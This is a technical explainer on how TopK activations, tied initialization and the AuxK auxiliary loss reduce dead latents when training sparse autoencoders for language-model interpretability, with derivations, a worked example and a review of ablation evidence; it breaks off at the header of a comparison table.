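# TopK activations, the AuxK loss and tied initialization: how Gao et al. (2024) kept latents alive in sparse autoencoders

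## What dead latents are, and what changes when TopK replaces the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers train SAEs because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

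During the training of a large SAE, many dictionary entries stop responding to any input and never start again. These entries are called dead latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), published by a team at OpenAI in June 2024, describes a training recipe that left only 7% of latents dead in an SAE with 16 million of them, trained on GPT-4. The recipe combines an activation function called TopK, an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, and an extra loss term called AuxK. TopK changes how the SAE achieves sparsity, and the other two ingredients are mainly responsible for keeping latents alive.

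### The ReLU baseline

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of $d$ numbers for every token. An SAE takes in one such vector, $x$, and tries to reproduce it. In between sit $n$ hidden units, the latents, and $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues worked with 512-dimensional activations and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. The standard design before TopK was

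$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is the direction that one latent reads from the input, and the latent's value before the ReLU is its pre-activation. ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero, and a latent "fires" on an input when its output is above zero. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_{dec}$, one per latent, each weighted by its latent's output. The encoder subtracts the bias $b_{pre}$ from the input, and the decoder adds it back to the output.

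Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations times a coefficient $\lambda$. Researchers want to minimize L0, the number of latents that fire on an input, but L0 changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. They use the L1 norm as a smooth substitute. Without a constraint on the decoder, the SAE could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Bricken and colleagues therefore held every column at length one.

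### Why a dead latent stays dead

Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error. For latent $i$, let $a_i$ be its pre-activation, $w_i$ its encoder row and $v_i$ its decoder column. On a single input the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2 z_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\,(\lambda - 2\, v_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{pre}),$$

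where $\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]$ equals 1 if the latent fires and 0 otherwise. If the latent is off, $z_i$ is zero and so is the indicator, and both gradients vanish. A latent that is off on every input gets no signal on its encoder row or its decoder column, however useful it might have been with slightly different weights.

The factor $(\lambda - 2\,v_i \cdot e)$ explains how latents die. Gradient descent strengthens a firing latent only if $v_i \cdot e$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, which requires its decoder column to align well enough with the current error. Otherwise each firing weakens it. Early in training most directions are close to random, so many latents fall short of this threshold, and once a latent's pre-activation is below zero on every input, no gradient pushes it back up. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) likewise explains that the penalty lowers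 activations whenever latents fire, and ReLU blocks the gradient when they don't. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, blamed the L1 penalty for "killing off features before they find a useful direction".

All latents share $b_{pre}$, and training keeps changing it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a dead latent can come back when this bias shifts enough to lift its pre-activation above zero. The latent's own weights don't change in this process, which can be very slow.

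Dead latents waste compute, since the encoder still evaluates them, and they leave fewer directions for the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues report that this makes the error substantially worse. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest SAE 2% of latents were dead, in the middle one 35%, and in the largest 65%, which left the largest with only about 12 million live latents. It was about eight times as wide as the middle SAE but had only a little over four times as many live latents.

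Dead latents reduce an SAE's coverage of rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latent, and compared this with how often each word appeared in the training data. In all three of their SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. The three curves of this likelihood against frequency nearly coincided when rescaled by the number of live latents. This suggests that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with roughly a billion live latents, and that the total number of latents is a poor guide to what an SAE will contain.

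### Resampling and ghost grads

The first widely known repair was to overwrite dead latents with new ones. Bricken and colleagues called this resampling, and ran it at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs, and give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
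3. For each dead latent, draw one input by those odds, scale it to length one and install it as the latent's decoder column.
4. Point the encoder row in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
5. Reset the optimizer's stored statistics for all the weights that changed.

New latents thus start out pointing toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Their encoder rows have a small norm, so they fire weakly at first and disturb the rest of the network less. Bricken and colleagues found that resampling gave lower loss and more latents that looked interpretable than either doing nothing or restarting dead latents at random. They noted that this evidence was partly anecdotal, that the loss still jumped at each resampling, and that resampling too often made training diverge.

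In January 2024 Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed a gentler method in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, called "ghost grads", which supplies the missing gradient at every step. The SAE runs a second forward pass using only the dead latents (those silent for 2 million tokens), with an exponential function in place of ReLU. An exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, so a gradient reaches a latent no matter how negative its pre-activation is. The method scales the output of this pass to half the length of the error left by the main pass, measures the mismatch between the two, rescales that mismatch to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds it to the total loss. Because the output is always too short, the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' pre-activations while turning their decoder columns toward whatever the live latents miss. AuxK is closely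 related to ghost grads.

Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents, often none, and results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live latents. Their method roughly doubled the compute required. They argued that this was often worthwhile because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could easily die even with resampling.

Confidence in ghost grads faded within weeks. In February Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and found that fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference, and the team said it did not understand well why or when they worked. The January post now carries a notice that the team's views have changed and refers readers to the March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, where the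 team wrote that several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements after other changes and bug fixes.

In Google DeepMind's replication, Senthooran Rajamanoharan found that ghost grads beat training with no repair but typically did worse than resampling, measured by how much of the language model's performance survived at a given L0. The likely reason, found by differentiating the ghost loss, is that each dead latent gets a larger update when fewer latents are dead, so a lone dead latent in a wide SAE gets an enormous one. Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead corrected this and made the method competitive with resampling on models from one layer up to 2.8 billion parameters. The correction also removed the benefit of Anthropic's bug. Rajamanoharan conjectured that the bug, by treating all latents as dead, had accidentally shrunk the oversized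 updates. Google DeepMind still saw no compelling reason to give up resampling as its default.

By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped both repairs. Its new setup, described in that month's *Circuits Updates* (2024), increased $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the team had scaled to single-digit millions of latents "without issues". A month later, Templeton and colleagues cited the April setup as their method, but 35% of the latents in their 4-million-latent SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet were dead.

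### TopK

Gao and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty altogether. Their encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stays the same, and the main loss is squared error alone, $\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. The idea comes from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced in 2013. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code so that no latent can output a negative number, though this made no visible difference to training: for reasonable choices of $k$, the $k$ largest values are almost always positive anyway.

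One advantage of TopK is that the experimenter sets L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, the experimenter sets $\lambda$ instead, and the same $\lambda$ can produce different L0 values on different activations. In Anthropic's April update, SAEs with $\lambda = 5$ and 131,072 latents had an average L0 of about 39 on a one-layer model's MLP activations, 70 on a four-layer model's MLP activations, and 33 on the four-layer model's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to). Comparing two L1 SAEs at equal sparsity therefore requires a search over $\lambda$ for each.

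TopK also avoids shrinkage. Suppose a single latent fires and its ideal value is $c$. With an L1 penalty, the SAE minimizes $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which has its minimum at $z = c - \lambda/2$, so the activation is always too small. Gao and colleagues tested for this in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were larger on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. But using them closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so shrinkage can't be the whole reason that TopK reconstructs better.

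There is fairly good evidence that TopK improves reconstruction. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, it gave lower error at the same L0 than ReLU or ProLU, an activation with a learned threshold. Its error was about the same as that of Gated SAEs, which compute separately which latents fire and how strongly. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. Gao and colleagues also used simple text patterns to predict when latents would fire. Precision was slightly lower for TopK latents than for ReLU latents, but recall was over 1.5 times as high, which suggests that TopK produces fewer stray weak activations. They acknowledge as a drawback that TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, whether or not that many are needed.

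None of these reasons concerns dead latents. For a TopK SAE the encoder gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\mathbf{1}[i \in \text{top } k]\,(v_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{pre}).$$

TopK removes the $\lambda$ term, which pushed down every latent that fired. The indicator remains, but it is harder to satisfy, because a latent now gets a gradient only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, and being positive is no longer enough. TopK also fixes the total number of activations per token. With 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the average latent fires once in about 60,000 tokens, and if some latents fire more often than that, others must fire less often.

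A latent can therefore die in two ways. Simon and colleagues call it *dead-by-ReLU* if its pre-activation is never positive, and *dead-by-TopK* if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. The gradient is zero in both cases, so the latent can recover only indirectly. A dead-by-TopK latent can return if the pre-activations ranked above its own shrink, whereas a dead-by-ReLU latent can return only if the shared bias moves.

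Experiments by Gao et al. confirm that TopK alone does not protect latents from dying. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. Their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, which they resampled four times during training, ended with no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs. They credit most of the reduction in their own SAEs to the starting weights and AuxK.

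## Setting the starting weights and adding the AuxK loss

Gao et al. (2024) initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder (tied initialization) and add the AuxK loss during training.

### The set-up, in order

Gao and colleagues first prepare the inputs. From each activation vector they subtract the average of its $d$ entries, and then they scale the vector to length one. The SAE itself takes five steps:

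1. Set $b_{pre}$ to the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled vectors.
2. Draw a random direction for each latent and store it, at length one, as the latent's decoder column.
3. Point the latent's encoder row in the same direction.
4. Multiply all encoder rows by a common factor, so that reconstructions start out about as long as the inputs.
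5. After every training step, rescale each decoder column to length one.

For step 1, the released code computes the median of 32,768 activations by repeated averaging, weighting each vector by one over its distance from the current estimate. Outliers therefore affect the result less than they would an ordinary mean. With $b_{pre}$ set to this median, latents initially respond to how an activation differs from a typical one.

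The factor in step 4 depends on how much the $k$ active directions overlap. If they are nearly perpendicular, $k$ equal contributions sum to a vector $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as one of them, and if they nearly coincide, the sum is $k$ times as long. The factor therefore scales between $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/k$. The scheme is elegant in theory because an infinitely wide SAE would have $k$ latents pointing exactly along any input and would reconstruct it perfectly before training. But Gao and colleagues found no benefit from it, so a new implementation can probably leave it out.

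Step 5 is necessary with an L1 penalty but optional with TopK. Gao and colleagues kept it because it lowered the error a little. When every column has length one, a latent's pre-activation equals the length of the vector it would add to the reconstruction, so TopK picks the $k$ largest contributions.

Part of each column's gradient is parallel to the column and can only change its length, which the rescaling then undoes. Gao and colleagues subtract this part before the gradient reaches Adam, the optimizer, because it would otherwise enter Adam's running averages and distort later updates.

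### The weights match only at the start

After step 3, the encoder and decoder are separate sets of weights, and they soon diverge because they receive different gradients. Earlier SAEs by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues instead used one set of weights for both throughout training. The word "tied" can mean either arrangement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for instance, lists "Tied weights: True" with a note that the matrices are tied only at initialization.

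A small example shows why the encoder and decoder weights should be free to separate. Suppose one latent writes along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(0.6, 0.8)$ should activate only the second latent, but if the first latent also reads along $(1, 0)$, it gets a pre-activation of 0.6. An encoder row of $(1, -0.75)$ would instead give zero on this input and still give 1 on $(1, 0)$. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions has many such overlaps, so the best direction to read from is often different from the best direction to write to.

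### Why a matching start should help

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, say tied initialization is meant to make each latent start as a roughly consistent "detector" and "writer" direction. The arithmetic below develops this idea into an argument about the first steps of training. Gao and colleagues did not test this argument as an explanation for their results.

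Let $x$ be an input after the subtraction of $b_{pre}$, and let a single latent read along a unit vector $w$, so that its activation is $a = w \cdot x$. If it also writes along $w$, the squared error is

$$\|x - a w\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - a^2.$$

The latent lowers the error by $a^2$ before it has learned anything. If it writes along an independent random unit vector $v$ instead, the squared error is

$$\|x - a v\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2a\,(v \cdot x) + a^2.$$

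The middle term averages to zero, so the latent on average raises the error by $a^2$.

An independent write direction is unlikely to help in high dimensions. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the overlap between a random unit vector and an input of length one is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Among 32,768 random latents, the largest pre-activation $a$ is about four times that, or 0.144. An independent write direction $v$ then helps only if $v \cdot x$ is above $a/2 = 0.072$, which has about a 2% chance.

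When many latents fire together, their directions overlap and their sum partly overshoots the input, so the advantage shrinks but does not disappear. For 32,768 latents with unit encoder rows and $k = 32$, the same kind of estimate gives an initial squared error about a quarter below $\|x\|^2$ if the decoder directions match the encoder's, and nearly half above it if they are independent.

Tied initialization affects latent death through the factor $v \cdot e$ in the encoder gradient. For a single latent whose write direction is independent of its read direction, $v \cdot e = v \cdot x - a$, which is almost always negative because TopK selected the latent for its large $a$. Each firing then weakens the latent, unless its decoder column turns toward useful directions quickly enough. If the latent's read and write directions are instead the same unit vector, $v \cdot e$ is exactly zero, so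 firing doesn't initially weaken it.

Jedryszek and Crook offer some indirect evidence that the starting arrangement has lasting effects. They trained SAEs with 1,568 latents and an L1 penalty on images of handwritten digits, repeating each run with three random seeds. With independent starting weights and unconstrained decoder columns, 3.6% of latents had a close match in a run with another seed. With tied initialization and unit-length columns, 48.3% did, but only 1.7% passed a stricter test that required the encoder and decoder to agree on the match. Because the comparison changed both the initialization and the column constraint, tied initialization may explain only part of the increase. Tied initialization and unit-length columns are both defaults in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark suite for SAEs.

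### The AuxK algorithm

Tied initialization acts once, and a latent can still die later. AuxK works throughout training. On each batch, the SAE makes its ordinary reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and then:

1. Flag as dead every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the main reconstruction leaves on each token, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. On each token, select the $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, and set all other latents to zero.
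4. Decode the selected latents with the ordinary decoder matrix, without the bias, to get $\hat{e}$, a reconstruction of the error.
5. Add the auxiliary loss to the main one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2.$$

The released code implements step 1 by keeping a counter for each latent and resetting it whenever the latent fires. Gao and colleagues usually trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, so 10 million tokens are about 76 batches. The code updates the counters before it selects latents for AuxK, so a latent that fires anywhere in a batch drops out of the auxiliary loss at once and is trained by the main loss again.

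For a selected latent $j$ with a positive pre-activation $a_j$, the auxiliary gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{aux}}{\partial v_j} = -2 a_j\,(e - \hat{e}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{aux}}{\partial w_j} = -2\,\big(v_j \cdot (e - \hat{e})\big)\,(x - b_{pre}).$$

These gradients have the same form as the main gradients of a TopK SAE, with $e - \hat{e}$ in place of $e$. To get a gradient, a dead latent now only has to rank among the top $k_{aux}$ dead latents, instead of outranking live ones. If fewer than $k_{aux}$ latents are dead, every dead latent with a positive pre-activation gets a gradient.

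AuxK adds about 10% to training compute, whereas ghost grads roughly doubled it. Much of the computation in training goes into the encoder's pre-activations, which AuxK reuses. The only extra work is decoding a few hundred latents and computing the matching gradients.

### Choosing the settings

Gao and colleagues set $k_{aux}$ to a power of two near half the width of the activations. For GPT-2 small, half the width is 384, which is midway between the powers 256 and 512, and they used 512. They typically set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and found that training was not very sensitive to either number.

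Adam probably explains some of the tolerance for different values of $\alpha$. It divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. The weights of a long-dead latent get their gradients only from AuxK, so a smaller $\alpha$ shrinks the gradient and the divisor together, and the update stays about the same size.

Other researchers have chosen very different values. The deep-network experiments in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) set $k_{aux}$ to the total number of latents and $\alpha$ to 0.0001, and counted a latent as dead after only 32 training steps of 1,024 inputs each. *FineScope* (2025) multiplies the auxiliary loss by the number of dead latents divided by $k_{aux}$, capped at one, so the loss shrinks as latents recover. This scaling resembles Google DeepMind's correction to ghost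 grads.

The auxiliary loss also needs its own normalization. Gao and colleagues scale the main loss by a fixed constant computed at the start of training. But the error $e$ shrinks as the SAE improves, so with a fixed constant the auxiliary loss would shrink too. They describe normalizing AuxK separately for each token. The released training code instead averages the squared mismatch over the whole batch and divides by the error of always predicting the batch's mean $e$. An implementation based on the paper alone will therefore weight tokens differently from the released code.

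At large scale, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as zero divided by zero). A single NaN can spread through all the weights and ruin a run, so Gao and colleagues set the auxiliary loss to zero whenever this happened.

### A worked example

The formula for AuxK does not specify whether gradients can flow through $e$ to the live latents or whether the dead latents pass through a ReLU. Both details matter a good deal in practice, and a two-dimensional example shows their effects. The example has input $x = (3, 1)$, $b_{pre} = 0$, $k = 1$, and four latents whose encoder rows and decoder columns are still equal. Two are dead, and $k_{aux} = 2$, so both are eligible for AuxK.

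| Latent | Direction | Status | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | live | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | live | 1 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | dead | 2.6 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | dead | −3 |

Latent 1 has the largest pre-activation, so the main reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (3, 0)$ and the error is $e = (0, 1)$. Latent 3 contributes $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which gives $\hat{e} = (1.56, 2.08)$. Before normalization, the auxiliary loss is

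$$(0 - 1.56)^2 + (1 - 2.08)^2 \approx 3.6,$$

and with $\alpha = 1/32$ it adds about 0.11 to the main loss of 1.

The auxiliary loss is 3.6, which is worse than the loss of 1 if latent 3 were inactive. Latent 3's activation of 2.6 is far too high because it is computed from the whole input, while the target is only the small part that latent 1 doesn't reconstruct. With latent 3's decoder column held fixed, its best activation is $v_3 \cdot e = 0.8$, which would reduce the loss to 0.36. The gradient on the encoder row therefore lowers the activation from 2.6 towards 0.8.

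Gradient descent also moves the decoder column along $(-2.5, 1.9)$, after the correction for column length removes the part of its gradient parallel to the column. This turns the column away from the first axis, which latent 1 already covers, and towards $e$.

AuxK thus lowers latent 3's response to this input, making it less likely to reach the top $k$. The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error left by the live ones, but doesn't directly reward them for firing. A dead latent becomes active again only when its pre-activation reaches the top $k$ on some other input.

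The released code treats $e$ as a fixed target, so AuxK sends no gradient back through $\hat{x}$, which keeps the dead latents' errors from altering the live latents. Otherwise, the auxiliary loss would also adjust latent 1. It could reduce the mismatch by lowering latent 1's activation from 3, the correct value for the first coordinate, to 1.44 to accommodate latent 3's poor prediction.

The code also applies a ReLU to the selected dead latents. Latent 4 has a pre-activation of −3, so its output is zero and it gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues also describe AuxK as applying ReLU first. This means AuxK can directly help dead-by-TopK latents on inputs where their pre-activations are positive, but it can't directly help dead-by-ReLU latents.

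Without the ReLU, latent 4 would contribute $-3 \times (-1, 0) = (3, 0)$, which would raise the auxiliary loss from 3.6 to about 22. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that raw negative values made training unstable in this way, and uses a leaky rectifier instead.

A mismatch in the decoder bias can also distort the AuxK loss. The released code decodes the dead latents with a function that automatically adds $b_{pre}$, so it also adds $b_{pre}$ to the target, and the two cancel. The equations in *Superposition disentanglement* add the decoder bias to $\hat{e}$ but not to $e$. In an SAE built exactly from those equations, the dead latents would have to cancel the bias before they could model the error.

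### AuxK across many layers

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues adapted AuxK to cross-layer transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026). A transcoder predicts the output of a model's MLP block from the block's input, so that researchers can follow the computation inside it. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The ByteDance team trained theirs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model, using 32,768 latents per layer.

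Their main TopK pools the latents of all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores on each token, an average of ten per layer. The score is the latent's positive pre-activation multiplied by the combined length of all its decoder columns. The columns have no fixed length here, so the pre-activation alone would not measure how much a latent adds to the output.

The auxiliary loss repeats this selection among dead latents only. It selects the 360 highest-scoring dead latents across all layers, decodes each into every layer it can write to, and sums the squared differences between the result and each layer's error. A layer with many high-scoring dead latents can therefore fill more of the 360 places than other layers. Zhuo and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1/32 and counted a latent as dead after 250 training steps without activating, or about 8.2 million tokens. They decoded the raw pre-activations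 without a ReLU, but negative pre-activations have a score of zero, so they can be selected only when a token has fewer than 360 dead latents with positive scores.

Zhuo and colleagues drew the encoder and decoder weights independently instead of using tied initialization. A direct transpose would not fit their design anyway, because a latent in the first layer has one encoder row and 36 decoder columns, and its inputs and outputs are different kinds of vector. Only 3.2% of latents were dead at the end of training. A version that selected ten latents separately in each layer ended with 3.0%, so pooling the selection across layers was not what kept latents alive. These low figures suggest that AuxK can work without tied initialization. However, training also began with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced this to 360 over the first quarter of the run. That schedule gives many more latents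 a gradient early on, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of AuxK.

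## Counting dead latents and reading the ablations

A dead-latent figure such as 7% depends on how many tokens the experimenter waits for a latent to fire. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens will usually be counted as dead over a 10-million-token window, and a longer window can only lower the count. Gao and colleagues took their 10-million-token window from Templeton and colleagues. It covers about 76 of the roughly 305,000 training steps in their largest run.

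### What the window can miss

If $k$ of an SAE's $n$ latents fire on each token, the average latent fires $Tk/n$ times over $T$ tokens. Over 10 million tokens, with an illustrative $k$ of 32, that is about 19 times for the SAE trained on GPT-4, which has 16.8 million latents, about 153 times for an SAE with 2 million latents, and about 2,440 times for one with 131,072. The same window is therefore a much stricter test for a wide SAE than for a narrow one.

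Some latents fire far less often than average. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in a window of $T$ = 10 million tokens is about $e^{-pT}$. This chance is negligible for a latent that fires once in a million tokens, 37% for one that fires once in 10 million, and 90% for one that fires once in 100 million. Real firings tend to come in bursts, because a document that mentions a topic once often mentions it again, so empty windows are probably more common than the formula suggests.

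Gao and colleagues measured how often latents fire in a sample of 15 million tokens. The logarithm of the firing rate roughly followed a bell curve, and the most common rate fell as SAEs got wider. In a distribution like this, a few very active latents raise the average, so most latents fire less often than average.

The spread of the curve determines how many working latents the window misses. With 16.8 million latents and $k = 32$ again, if one standard deviation is a factor of three in firing rate, the median latent fires about 10 times per window, and about 3% of latents count as dead even though all of them work. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the median latent fires only 1.3 times, and more than a third of latents are wrongly counted as dead. These spreads are assumptions, but they show that if a few percent of latents in a very wide SAE count as dead, some of those could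 be working latents that fire rarely.

The window also affects training, because AuxK starts to update a latent as soon as it counts as dead. Gao and colleagues therefore describe one firing per 10 million tokens as "in some sense the minimum density", though they add that the small weight on AuxK may allow lower rates. A latent that has learned a concept that appears once per 100 million tokens would spend about 90% of its time flagged as dead. During that time, AuxK would train it to reconstruct errors on unrelated inputs, which could overwrite what it had learned.

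### The ablation at 2 million latents

The main evidence for the recipe comes from SAEs with 2 million latents and $k = 32$, trained on GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues trained them with and without AuxK and tied initialization and tracked the number of dead latents during training. Up to 90% of latents were dead when they used neither technique, but with either or both, the number spiked early and then generally fell. They show the results as curves and give no final percentage for either technique alone, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

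Rare firing cannot explain why 90% of latents are counted as dead. At this width the average latent should fire 153 times per window, and even with the wider of the two spreads above, only about 13% of working latents would never fire in a window. When 90% of latents are dead, the remaining 210,000 or so share all the activations and fire about ten times as often as they would in a fully live SAE.

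The counting rule may partly explain the early spike in dead latents. No latent can count as dead until 10 million tokens have passed, so AuxK has nothing to train for the first 76 steps. Many of the 2 million random starting directions probably never reach the top 32 in that time, and they would all be counted as dead at once.

The later decline in dead latents is easy to understand with AuxK, which gives them a gradient. It is more surprising with tied initialization alone, because without AuxK dead latents can recover only indirectly. Tied initialization may leave many latents close enough to the top $k$ to recover this way.

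### Initialization and learning rate

In a second ablation, Gao and colleagues varied the starting weights of SAEs with 131,072 latents, again with $k = 32$ on GPT-2 small. They measured normalized MSE, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Tied initialization lowered it substantially. The encoder scaling made no difference when used with tied initialization and slightly increased the error without it.

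This ablation is evidence that tied initialization improves reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence that it keeps latents alive. The lower error could come from more live latents, better directions among the live ones, or both. In a related test at the same width, removing the encoder bias $b_{enc}$ did not change the final error, though training converged slightly more slowly.

Lower learning rates may also reduce the number of dead latents, though Gao and colleagues call their evidence for this anecdotal. In one case, they gradually lowered the learning rate of an SAE that had been trained for the lowest error at a fixed compute budget, and the number of dead latents fell. A plausible reason is that a large update can push a latent out of the top $k$ on every input at once, while smaller updates let it keep firing and adjust.

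Two runs can end with different numbers of dead latents partly because they used different learning rates, which complicates comparisons between SAEs of different sizes. The largest learning rate at which training converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE with eight times as many latents needs a rate nearly three times lower. The best rate for training to convergence was also about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget.

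### The 16-million-latent run

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. About 1.2 million of its latents (7%) were dead, leaving about 15.6 million live. Templeton and colleagues, who counted dead latents over the same window, had about 12 million live latents in an SAE twice as wide. But the two SAEs also differed in language model, activation function and training data, so AuxK and tied initialization may not account for the whole difference.

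Gao et al. did not run an ablation at 16 million latents. The 90% result at 2 million suggests that an SAE this large would have lost most of its latents without the recipe, but this extrapolates from a much smaller language model and an SAE one-eighth as wide.

The run also stopped before convergence because of limited compute. For SAEs on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Eight times as many latents therefore need about 3.9 times as many tokens, or less than half as many per latent. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must stop holding at some width, since each latent would otherwise get almost no training signal.

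The 7% could overstate how many latents were permanently dead. In the smaller ablation, the number of dead latents kept falling during training, and Gao and colleagues write that AuxK generally eliminates almost all of them by the end, so a longer run might have revived more. Some of the 7% may also have been working latents that fire very rarely. Counting again over 100 million tokens would help distinguish these from dead latents, because a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would then almost certainly show up.

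### ReLU recipes with few dead latents

Methods other than TopK with AuxK can also keep the number of dead latents low. The ReLU, Gated and ProLU baselines that Gao and colleagues trained generally had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs. To limit dead latents in these baselines, they used resampling on GPT-2 small, in runs of 38 to 51 billion tokens, and gradually increased the L1 penalty on GPT-4, following Anthropic's April 2024 recipe.

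Gao et al. compared activation functions at a fixed width of 32,768 or 131,072 latents, so their results provide little evidence about very wide SAEs.

Anthropic's April recipe is a harder case for AuxK, because it kept fewer than 1% of latents dead with ReLU, an L1 penalty and no repair during training. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|v_i\|_2,$$

where $v_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. Because the penalty includes the length of each column, the columns no longer need a fixed length. Anthropic believed this was the most important change from its 2023 method.

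Other parts of the recipe could also have kept latents from dying. Initialization was tied, with decoder columns typically having a norm of about 0.1. $\lambda$ rose gradually, which gave latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty reached full strength. The learning rate also fell to zero over the last 20% of training, and lower learning rates have been observed to reduce death.

Anthropic did not test every choice separately, so it is unclear which ones mattered. The team also saw no improvement in loss from adding resampling or ghost grads. AuxK is therefore not always necessary, but the evidence is again strongest for moderate widths. The example runs in the update had 131,072 latents, and with $\lambda = 5$ the average latent would fire about 2,500 to 5,300 times in 10 million samples. Anthropic also warned that the error at initialization grew with the number of latents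 and might cause problems in very wide SAEs. Templeton and colleagues used the same method in wider SAEs and found high shares of dead latents, which also suggests that it works less well at large widths.

### Later comparisons with and without AuxK

Two papers from 2026 compare SAEs trained with and without AuxK, and both find many dead latents at much smaller widths. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs for medical search at the health technology company Doctolib. The inputs were text embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, one per passage or query. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training passages or queries.

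Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained SAEs on the language models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the $kN$ largest activations across all $N$ tokens in a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Their SAEs averaged 80 active latents per token. The table gives the results for their standard encoder alongside those for the Gemini embeddings.

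| Activations | Latents without AuxK | Dead without AuxK | Latents with AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
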